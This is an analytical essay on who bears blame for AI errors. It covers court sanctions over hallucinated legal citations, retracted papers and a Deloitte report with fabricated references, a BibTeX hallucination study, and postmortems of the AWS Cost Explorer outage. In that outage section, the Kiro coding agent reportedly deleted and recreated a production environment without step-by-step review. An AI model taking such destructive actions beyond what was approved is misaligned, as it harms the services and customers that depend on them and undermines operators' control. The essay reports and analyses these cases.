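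Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a legal AI vendor's summary of 19 matters, describes several orders that divide the penalty between the lawyers who prepared a filing and colleagues who did not review it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited hallucinated cases. One side's visiting lawyer had used generative AI to draft, the other side's visiting lawyer had used an AI tool for research, and neither had verified the results. The local lawyers had neither drafted nor reviewed the filings. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in Wyoming, the drafter used his firm's own AI platform, and eight of the nine cases he cited were fake. Two colleagues signed the motions without reviewing them.

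In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The court fined the lead lawyer $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation, for a total of $15,500. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court also divided about $94,700 of the other side's legal fees between the lead lawyer and local counsel, who had failed to "meaningfully participate".

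In January 2026 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) sanctioned lead and local counsel who had filed memoranda with several false citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, while the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers. In the most recent order, a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported in November 2026. Local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge sanctioned only the other two.

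| Case | Lead lawyers or drafters | Local counsel or other signers |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* (February 2025) | Removed from the case, $3,000 | $1,000 each |
| *Couvrette* (December 2025, fees set March 2026) | $15,500 fine and 85% of the fees, over $80,000 | 15% of the fees, over $14,000 |
| Pennsylvania (January 2026) | $4,000 | Had to share his firm's AI policy |
| *Withers* (June 2026) | Barred from the district for two years; fines of $2,500 and $3,500 | Removed from the case, $1,000 each |
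| Delaware (reported November 2026) | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | Breach of professional rules, no fine |

In all five cases, local counsel or the other signers received lighter penalties than the lawyers who led or drafted. Signing is enough for a breach, but the penalty tends to depend on what each person did. Courts do not always make this distinction. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, a partner had used ChatGPT and two other lawyers had signed. The court publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

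Local counsel who receive a brief at the last minute find it harder to prevent errors, which helps to justify treating them more lightly. But they can refuse to sign, and a court that routinely excuses late delivery gives them a reason not to ask for drafts earlier. The Oregon court avoided this problem by making local counsel pay a 15% share for having stayed out of the work. That share is also the closest these orders come to the numerical shares that Ferey and Dehez calculate.

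Courts also differ on whether to sanction the lawyer's firm. Rule 11 makes the firm jointly responsible unless circumstances are exceptional, and in *Mata* the firm shared the fine. The court in *Johnson* released the firm without sanction. In an Illinois state case, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, the firm had to pay $49,500 and the lawyer $10,000.

### When the client has a part in it

A client usually sees a brief late, if at all, and pays a lawyer to check it. In *Couvrette*, however, one of the clients may have helped generate the fake citations with an unidentified AI tool, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*. This emerged during the argument over sanctions. The court called this client a "serial self-represented litigator" and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims because the evidence suggested that the client had taken part. The lawyers still had to pay. Even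 if the fake citations came from the client's tool, the lawyers should have caught them, and they had not run the citations through a standard checking service.

A New York appeals court sanctioned both lawyer and client in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a long-running foreclosure case in which five filings cited at least 23 fabricated cases. Rovini reports that the lawyer had to pay $5,000 for the fabrications. The court also ordered the lawyer and the client to pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and cited signs that the client had written some of the papers. In *Pauliah*, a Mississippi case, a federal court ordered the plaintiff's former lawyer to pay $4,000 and the plaintiff to pay $1,000, according to the *AI sanction cases archive* (2025).

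Clients can also be penalised for their lawyer's conduct alone. Wilner wrote that Mrs Lacey was clearly not at fault but would have to go without the documents her lawyers had sought, though she would not have to pay any of the money. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) describes a harsher result in a New York trademark case. After three rounds of false citations, the judge decided to enter judgment against the lawyer's client, a company called Affable Avenue. That may deter lawyers, but it is a strange way to assign fault, because a client in that position is less likely to catch a fake case than anyone else involved.

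### Opponents who did not look

Opposing lawyers have reason to look for weaknesses in a brief, and in *Mata* they found the fake citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a 2025 Minnesota case, the opposing lawyer did not check the citations, and the court discovered that the cited cases did not exist. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that the court called this "troubling" and said it should not be "the last line of defense". The court said that lawyers must do a basic check of the other side's citations, but it imposed no sanction because the opposing lawyer had cited no fake cases himself.

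In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to the problem.

The most severe result came in a dispute over custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then put the same cases into a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. That lawyer's client appealed because the order relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that the client had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the draft. Unlike the opponent in *Nuvola*, who only missed the error, this lawyer copied the fake citations into a new document and asked a judge to sign it, which is close to what the associate does by pasting the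 chatbot's paragraph into the brief.

Lawyers and judges disagree about whether lawyers must check the citations in their opponents' filings. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* maintains that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no general duty to police the other side's filings. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own papers are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". New York appeal judges took a stricter view in *Landberg v. City of New York*. One told a lawyer that she would have noticed the fake citations if she had been doing the work. Another lawyer, who represented the city, said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about her client.

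*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would support Wilkinson, since nobody had assigned the opponent to check. But courts are now starting to assign that job, and *Nuvola* is a fair way to begin because the lawyer received a public warning and no fine, and other lawyers now know what that court expects.

### Evidence and false explanations

Proving that a case does not exist is usually easy. In *Mata*, the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not real, and its docket number belonged to another case. Finding out who or what invented a case is harder, and judges mostly learn it from admissions, many of which come late. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado case, the lawyer acknowledged using AI only when the judge asked him in court.

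Chat records can help a court assign fault, but they can also mislead it. Schwartz submitted screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and the chatbot answered that it was. He first presented them as proof that ChatGPT had misled him. Two weeks later he said that he had asked the question only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. The screenshots had no dates, so they were consistent with both accounts. Castel treated the change in Schwartz's account as evidence of bad faith.

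Drafts and emails were more useful in *Lacey*. Wilner compared three versions of the brief, the AI-generated outline and the email sent with the last version, and saw that the lawyers had removed the two problems he had mentioned and left the others. Fee records were relevant to the size of the award. The insurer's lawyers attested to nearly $25,000 in costs, but Wilner awarded $5,000 because he thought deterrence did not require more.

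Some courts never find out whether AI was involved. In the Fourth Circuit's *In re Nwaubani*, the lawyer denied using AI, and the court left the question open. It held that citing nonexistent cases broke the professional rules regardless of where the citations came from. Sanctions orders are therefore limited evidence of how AI errors arise, since an order may omit the origin of the citations or include only the lawyer's account of it.

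Judges often treat a false explanation as more serious than the fake case. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief. The lawyer's first response to the court did not mention AI. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if she had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months, citing a "repeated failure of candor". One of them had told the judges three times that AI was not used, then said it might have been.

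The Ohio Supreme Court went further on 24 November 2026, when it indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that her brief in a lawsuit against the city cited four nonexistent cases. A federal judge told her to supply them or explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The federal court fined her $7,500 and declined to hold her client in contempt. The suspension also covered other misconduct, including neglect in a roofing dispute that led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

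Lawyers who quickly admit to fabricated citations sometimes avoid a penalty. An Oregon firm that had included two fake citations promptly acknowledged the problem and took steps that satisfied the court. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports a similar outcome in California, where the judge sanctioned a lawyer for cancelling a deposition at the last minute but not for a fake citation.

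The size of the fines is a poor guide to how much honesty reduces a sanction, because the cases differ in the number of fake citations, the court and the rule it applied. The *Wadsworth* drafter, whom the court credited with honesty, paid $3,000 and was removed from the case, while the *Fletcher* lawyer paid $2,500. The Fifth Circuit gave much better evidence when it said it would have been more lenient in *Fletcher* if the lawyer had been honest. Fault for concealment is also easier to assign than fault for the original error. A chatbot may have invented the case, but the lawyer alone decides what to answer when an opponent or a judge asks about it.

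### Legal research tools and their makers

Courts have not accepted a lawyer's reliance on a paid professional research product as an excuse. In the Pennsylvania case, the lawyer had to pay $4,000 even though the eight fake citations came from a product described in a quotation in Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". A Connecticut federal court's *Sanctions Order* (2025) found that a lawyer who had used the research tool Descrybe.AI "abdicated his responsibilities" under Rule 11.

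In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer used a legal research tool to draft two briefs. The briefs cited only real cases, but they included three invented quotations and misstated what two of the cases had decided. Checking that the cases existed would not have revealed these errors. The Sixth Circuit gave the lawyer credit for responding promptly and candidly but still denied him payment for the appeal. It warned that the risk persists even when "trusted legal technology providers" supply the tools.

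The most recent example involves an AI tool from Westlaw, one of the standard legal databases. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking legal propositions from the tool without confirming them. The admission establishes that the author didn't check the propositions, but not whether the tool stated the law wrongly or the author misapplied a correct answer.

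Demir also cites a 2025 evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of which their makers had advertised as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asks ten questions has about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if the errors are independent:

$$1 - 0.83^{10} \approx 0.84$$

The tools may have improved since then, but given figures like these, relying on their output without checking it is hard to call a reasonable inquiry. Checking with another AI product is no better if nobody reads the result. The lawyer in *Noland* ran his drafts through ChatGPT to improve them and then through other AI platforms to look for errors. He filed the opening brief without reading the final text, and 21 of its 23 case quotations were fabricated.

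The same figures support an objection to putting all the blame on the lawyer who signs the filing. The tool's maker may well be the cheapest cost avoider in Calabresi's sense, meaning the party that could prevent the errors at the lowest cost. But sanctions give the maker little reason to act, because the lawyer pays them and in many orders the court doesn't name the tool.

A judge can enforce the signer's duty quickly and with little evidence. The signature is on the brief, and the court can check whether the cited case exists and ask the lawyer what happened. To hold the tool's maker responsible, the court would need the lawyer's prompts, the tool's answers, the version in use and the maker's warnings. In *Lacey*, even the person who had used the tools could not say which of them, if any, had failed. Making the lawyer's liability depend on such questions would also give every lawyer a reason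 to blame the software.

Rule 11 gives judges no obvious way to sanction the company that made the tool. It allows sanctions against "any attorney, law firm, or party" responsible for a violation, and the toolmaker is ordinarily none of these. A sanctioned lawyer who wanted to recover the money from the toolmaker would need a separate claim, such as breach of contract or product liability. In its defense, the company could point to its terms of use and the lawyer's failure to check the citations. Vaquill AI's list of 19 matters includes no payment by a toolmaker and no attempt by a sanctioned lawyer to recover from one, but a list of sanctions would not normally include a later lawsuit or private settlement.

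The reply is a convincing defence of what judges do, because a court needs someone who will answer for a brief promptly. But it doesn't show that the tool worked properly or that its maker owes nothing. The signer could pay first and later recover part of the money from the maker, as under joint and several liability.

### Professional rules and proposed changes

Lawyers must also follow the professional rules of the state that licenses them. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model rules to generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and the model rules bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them. According to Vaquill AI's summary, lawyers should understand the benefits and risks of the tools they use or consult someone who does, and must carefully review any output they submit to a court. Managers and supervisors must set policies and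 supervise the people who use the tools. This last duty covers a firm that, like the one in the invented case, gave an associate a chatbot and no time to check its work.

Two large states are considering more specific rules. The State Bar of California has proposed amending its rule on candour to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. According to Demir, public comment had closed on 6 August and the change had not been adopted as of October 2026. The Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval on 26 June 2026 to amendments under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

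Both proposals would leave less room to argue over what a "reasonable" inquiry includes. A lawyer could no longer say, as LoDuca in effect did, that reading a brief for style was enough. The Texas wording also covers invented quotations and holdings, which were the problem in *Farris* and which a lookup of case names would miss. The Fifth Circuit, however, considered a certification rule for AI and decided its existing rules were sufficient.

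## Retracted papers and the division of blame among authors, journals and tools

About two dozen research papers contain the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which refers to a technique that does not exist. The phrase is meaningless, although electron microscopes are real and biologists call some cells vegetative. Researchers have traced the error through scanning software, people and language models, further back than most errors of this kind.

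### How a nonsense phrase reached the journals

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in waste water, and in November 2022 commented on it under a pseudonym on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer outside academia who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov found more examples, mostly in papers with authors from Iran, and suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" stands directly opposite "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

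Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They identified two papers from the 1950s whose scanned text runs the columns together, and gave snippets of them to several models to see how each would continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also turned up in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

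These tests show that some models had learned the phrase, and roughly when, but not where they got it. Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and inferred that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could trace the phrase beyond the models only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

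The phrase may not have come only from the bad scans. Two Iranian papers used it in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Snoswell and colleagues suspect a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. The publisher MDPI later corrected "vegetative" to "scanning" in another paper, which fits this explanation. Still, the explanation rests on the similarity of the two words, without a draft that shows somebody confusing them.

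The step from a model to any particular paper is the least certain. A model could have supplied the phrase to an author after 2020, but so could a translator or an earlier paper. Magazinov thought a network of fraudsters might have copied machine-generated text from one paper to another. The waste water paper also matched an advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram. If its authors bought their authorship, they may not know who wrote the phrase.

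It is much easier to see who missed the term: reviewers and editors at several journals let it through, though it should have puzzled anyone who knew the technique. Springer Nature retracted the waste water paper in 2024, citing a compromised peer review process and "nonstandard phrases" among other concerns. Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of its papers, whose senior author was also an editor at the journal. According to Retraction Watch, Elsevier said the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov ridiculed this explanation because the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. By then, the journal's editor-in-chief had looked at the phrase and approved it, whoever or whatever first wrote it.

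### A paper, a textbook and a consultant's report

Fabricated references are usually easier to trace, because the authors are still available to answer questions. In October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (Bai, 2025), by the PhD student Yiming Bai, her professor Paul Yip and four others. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reports that at least 20 of the paper's 61 references appeared not to exist.

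Yip said that Bai had used AI to help with the references without verifying them, and that he learned this from her only after seeing the allegations online. Bai therefore missed the first check. Yip was the corresponding author, who deals with the journal and in this case was also responsible for oversight, so he missed another. One of the nonexistent papers listed him as an author, so nobody was better placed to notice that it was fake.

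The journal's editorial office initially described the problem as "some mismatches and inaccuracies", blamed it on the author's oversight and promised a correction. It said the conclusions were unaffected. That is plausible for the paper's calculations, which use official statistics, but less so for its explanations of them, which rely on other people's research. The journal retracted the paper on 15 December. According to *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (Ngo, 2025), the journal acknowledged in the retraction note that its editorial office had overlooked checking the references.

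Yip had argued that there was no breach of academic integrity because the content itself was not fabricated, but the University of Hong Kong took disciplinary action. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that Yip stepped down as associate dean and left his research committees, while Bai faced the university's disciplinary procedures. The news reports mention no penalty for the other four authors or for anyone at the journal.

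The origin of the errors is less clear in *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, a Springer Nature textbook by Govindakumar Madhavan. After a reader's tip, Retraction Watch checked 18 of its 46 citations and found that two-thirds of those did not exist or had substantial errors. When asked whether he had used a language model to write the text, Madhavan did not say. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Book on Machine Learning Is Full of Made-Up Citations* (2025) quotes his reply that it is hard to tell reliably whether AI generated something.

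The publisher then tried to verify all the references and could not find 25 of them. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025) quotes the publisher's notice, which says that the series editor and publisher "no longer have confidence in the reliability of this book" and that Madhavan had not explicitly said whether he agreed with the retraction. As the only author, he had the duty to check the references, and every chapter of his book is now marked "retracted". The publisher had sold a book in which more than half the references were unverifiable, but the passages that Retraction Watch quotes don't explain how that happened.

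In December 2025 a medical journal retracted *Research Progress and Clinical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Tang and Zhao, 2025), an article about AI in the care of older pregnant women. Someone outside the journal had questioned one reference, and the publisher found problems with others. The author replied but could not resolve the concerns. The retraction notice does not state who or what introduced the bad references, or whether the authors had used AI.

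The consulting firm Deloitte gave a much more specific account, because it had a client with a contract. In July 2025 it delivered a review of the system that Australia's employment department uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. The following month a journalist told the department that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte said in a letter, later released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), that its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, its own AI platform, just before issuing the report. They used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, and had given them a full list of sources and the draft citations. People reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

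The client disputed part of this account. In letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, a senior official wrote that the department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, and that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the citation errors. She asked the firm to return its final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Paoli (2025) reported in October that Deloitte would refund part of the report's price of about US$290,000. Paoli also mentioned a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The quotation may have come from the shortened case summary, but in its letters, Deloitte said only that the summary contained errors.

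In a formal apology that month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This was a more serious admission than its earlier one, that a review had failed to catch everything. In its covering letter for the corrected report, Deloitte explained that the methodology sections now disclose the AI tool for analysing code, which the department had agreed to. It mentioned no such disclosure for the tools it had blamed for the false citations.

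The department had paid for a report of professional quality and had not received one, so it could ask for money back without proving which tool had produced each made-up book. A journal's readers have no such contract, so they depend on the publisher to investigate.

### What the rules require

Journals most often cite the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers. Both hold that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The people named as authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including any part an AI tool wrote.

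Under the ICMJE's version of this duty, each author agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved. An author can meet this duty by helping to find out what went wrong and supporting a retraction if one is needed, even if they neither caused the error nor are to blame for it.

The Star reports that Springer Nature requires authors to disclose any use of language models beyond basic copy editing, and the Hong Kong paper contained no such disclosure. Wiley makes authors responsible for the accuracy of whatever a tool provides and for listing the correct references. Robert Davison, who edits a Wiley journal, thinks editors must verify reference lists too. He doesn't check every reference, because he knows the field well enough to spot fakes, some of which have named him as the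 author. That works for a specialist editor in a small field, but probably not for a publisher's textbook division.

COPE's guidance treats retraction as a way to correct the literature, not to punish authors, which helps explain why retraction notices are often vague. An editor who finds that half of a book's references cannot be verified has enough reason to retract it, and may be unable to make the author explain. Retraction notices are therefore good evidence that a work is unreliable, but they usually contain less evidence than court orders about how the errors occurred.

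Penalties for hallucinated references are becoming harsher. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that researchers who use them face a ban from arXiv, a website where many scientists post papers before peer review. It also reports that final checks at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers. The organisers published a statement on "desk rejecting" such papers, which normally means rejecting them without review. When a paper is rejected, every author loses the publication, including those who did not work on the reference list.

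Springer Nature has also begun to act before an investigation is complete. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026) reports that the publisher will issue these notices, which warn readers about possible problems, and that it is rejecting new submissions from certain projects or individuals while it investigates. This protects readers sooner, but an author who turns out to have done nothing wrong will have lost time and perhaps a contract.

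The risk of accusing the wrong people is greater if publishers rely on software. Badalova and Mayr tried five reference-checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which they had identified by hand as problematic. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones. The test was small, but it is enough to show that a person should check each flagged reference before anyone loses a publication over it.

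### Co-authors who did not write the faulty part

Yip said that the Hong Kong paper's other authors had given advice and helped with the data analysis. If one of them had only checked the statistics, it would seem harsh to hold that person responsible for a reference list that a student compiled with AI without telling anyone.

Readers cannot see how co-authors divided the work, which is a better reason for joint responsibility than the usual one, that people who share the credit should share the risk. If each author answered only for their own part, an error between two parts might be nobody's responsibility. The two law firms in *Lacey* had this problem, because each assumed that somebody else had checked the citations.

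Lack of expertise is also a weak excuse for a co-author who missed fabricated references. A statistician may be unable to judge a colleague's laboratory work, but anyone can look up whether a paper exists. At two minutes each, checking the 61 references in the Hong Kong paper would have taken about two hours. It would be wasteful for all six authors to do this, and one careful check is enough if everyone knows whose job it is.

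Co-authors should therefore share some consequences but not others. A retraction has to apply to the whole paper, and every author should help to put the record right. Discipline should depend on what each person did, what they knew and what they had agreed to check. The University of Hong Kong's reported penalties roughly follow this principle, since they fell on the student who had used the AI and the professor who had overseen the work. An automatic ban on all six authors would ignore these differences in responsibility.

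Contribution statements, in which authors set out who did what, would make it easier to divide the blame. The Hong Kong paper has none, so the public account of who prepared the references comes mainly from Yip. By contrast, Badalova and Mayr state that Badalova drafted the manuscript and Mayr supervised the study and reviewed the text. If one of their references proved false, an editor would know to ask Badalova first about its origin and Mayr about the review.

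Even the authors' statement does not identify who compiled or checked the reference list. A useful statement would identify the person who did each job and any AI tool involved. It would still be the authors' own account, and a senior author could list a student as the checker without giving them time to check. That is a reason to ask for the statement before publication, with every author's agreement, when nobody yet has an error to explain.

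### Invented references and damaged ones

A reference that fails a lookup may be invented, or it may cite a real paper with the wrong title, year or page number. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often AI models get the details of real papers wrong. Many scientists build their reference lists with BibTeX, a text format that stores the parts of a reference, such as author, title and year, in separate fields.

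The researchers gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author or authors of 931 papers in four subjects, and asked for each paper's BibTeX entry. These were single requests, not part of an agent's work on a whole paper. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. They got 92.7% of fields right for heavily cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones, although they searched the web for nearly all of the recent papers.

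The researchers also gave two of the models a tool that fetches records from bibliographic databases. It repaired some kinds of error much more often than others:

| Problem with a field | Example | Share of all fields, three models | Errors repaired with the tool, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No issue number | 10.1% | 49.2% |
| Partly correct | A slightly different title | 3.5% | 47.5% |
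| Fabricated | Page numbers with no source | 1.8% | 18.1% |
| Substituted | Details of another paper | 1.0% | 14.9% |

The way the developers connected the tool also affected how many errors GPT-5 introduced. When it searched, consulted the database and wrote the entry in one process, it introduced errors into 4.3% of the fields that it had previously got right. That fell to 1.0% when it was given the finished entry alongside the database record and only had to revise. The model and the database were the same in both cases, so an engineer trying to reduce these errors should look at how the two are connected.

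The pattern of errors in an entry gives some clue to their cause. When a model got the journal or conference wrong, it also got the DOI (a permanent identifier for the paper) wrong 98% of the time, which suggests that it had the wrong record. When it got the title wrong, it got the author wrong only 33% of the time, and many of the title errors were small differences in formatting. Of the faulty entries, 65.2% had errors in only one or two fields.

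An error in a damaged reference is easier to trace than a wholly invented reference. The real paper exists, so an investigator can compare it with successive drafts and find the step at which the details changed. The sentence that cites it may still be well supported. A wholly invented reference has no original to compare, so the investigator has to ask whether anyone ever had a source for the sentence.

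Deloitte's report seems to contain both kinds of error. It cited a 2024 article by Terry Carney in the right journal and issue but under the wrong title, a mistake a formatting tool could have made. According to the journalist's enquiry in the papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report also used the article to support a point about software design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Formatting cannot explain that error. If Deloitte's account of how it used AI is complete, a person probably misused the article before the tool got its title wrong.

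The report also cited two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written blog posts with similar titles. If those posts were on the source list that Deloitte's staff gave to the tools, the model may have turned them into books. If not, the false citations may already have been in the draft. Checking the source list and the draft's citations would show which happened.

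The distinction also affects how serious an error sounds. Deloitte's staff first told the department that the problem was limited to poorly transcribed citations, and the Hong Kong journal described "mismatches and inaccuracies". Both descriptions suggest real sources cited with wrong details, but the university's investigation in Hong Kong found that some of the publications did not exist.

Sometimes even a model's full output is not enough to trace a wrong detail. A model may find the right paper online and then report its page numbers incorrectly. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether the models they tested had copied a field from a web page or reconstructed it from their training. They would have needed a record of where each piece of the output came from to find out, and they write that no current interface to these models provides one.

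## Software incidents and disputes over "user error" and "AI error"

People who investigate software failures often have better records than journal editors do, because computers log many of the commands they run. An engineer can often see which command deleted a database and whose account sent it. People still argue about fault, because the command is only the last step and they disagree about who or what made it possible.

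After a serious failure, many software companies write a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its guide to running large systems, says a postmortem should record the incident, its impact, the repairs, the root causes and the steps to stop it from happening again. Google expects one after any data loss, for example, or when monitoring misses a problem.

A blameless postmortem identifies the causes of an incident without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour. Its writers assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google traces the approach to healthcare and avionics. It argues that people who fear punishment hide problems, and that a company can change its systems more easily than its people. In one of its examples, an engineer released an update that took down a critical service, rolled it back within four minutes, and received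 two bonuses and a round of applause.

A blameless postmortem still states specifically what people did. In the invented example of the brief, it would record that the associate skipped the lookup. Reviewers would then ask why the firm had left so little time for it and why the filing system accepted a citation that matched nothing.

The argument about fear does not apply to an AI model, which has no job to lose, so a postmortem can name the model freely. But naming the model may do considerable harm to the company that sells it.

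### What customers and courts still need to know

A blameless postmortem is a good way to decide what should change, but it doesn't establish whether somebody broke a duty or who should pay. Assuming good intentions helps engineers speak openly, but it removes the question the judge in *Mata* had to answer, about what each lawyer knew and when. Customers can't work out who owes them a refund from a list of contributing causes, because the company best placed to prevent the next incident may have kept every promise it made.

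Customers and courts may never see a company's postmortem. Customers usually get a public statement instead. Google, for example, shares its postmortems with its own engineers. Ezell and colleagues point out that when incident reports stay inside a company, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the company to account, and that developers have little incentive to publish some of what they find.

### The Cost Explorer outage

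Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers their spending. In mid-December 2025, the tool stopped working in one region in mainland China. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that an AI agent had caused the outage. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

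Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the problem came from a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also called the event extremely limited, because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget quotes the company as saying the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

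These accounts hardly conflict, because the newspaper's sources described what the agent did and Amazon described why the agent was able to do it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. In the same statement, Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". Since Amazon was willing to deny that report outright, its failure to deny the deletion makes the sources' account of it somewhat more likely to be true.

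If so, both the agent's action and the role were but-for causes. The environment would have survived if Kiro had tried a different repair, or if the role had not allowed the deletion. The two causes were parts of the same event, but the company presented them as alternatives when it called the incident "user error, not AI error".

It is also unclear who the "user" was. One person may have run Kiro while another had set up the role, and Amazon did not distinguish between them in its statement. An engineer whose permissions were broader than expected may not have known what those permissions allowed.

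It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action. If the engineer approved a proposal to delete the environment, "user error" is a fair description. If the broad role meant that Kiro never requested approval, more of the fault lies with the product's design. A senior AWS employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, said that engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention". This suggests that nobody was reviewing each step, but it leaves open whether the engineers chose this or it was the tool's default behaviour.

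The same employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of staff to use the tool every week and tracked how many did. A company that sets such a target should expect people to use the agent with roles that nobody had reviewed for agent use. Management therefore bears some of the fault under the test of foresight.

Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If nobody was assigned to do peer review in December, the organisation was responsible for the omission, not an individual reviewer. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that an AI tool shouldn't have so much access without peer review.

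Developers elsewhere commonly skip review too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Only 48% of the developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% did not trust such code to work correctly. These figures make it harder to argue that one engineer's carelessness explains the outage.

### Compared with what?

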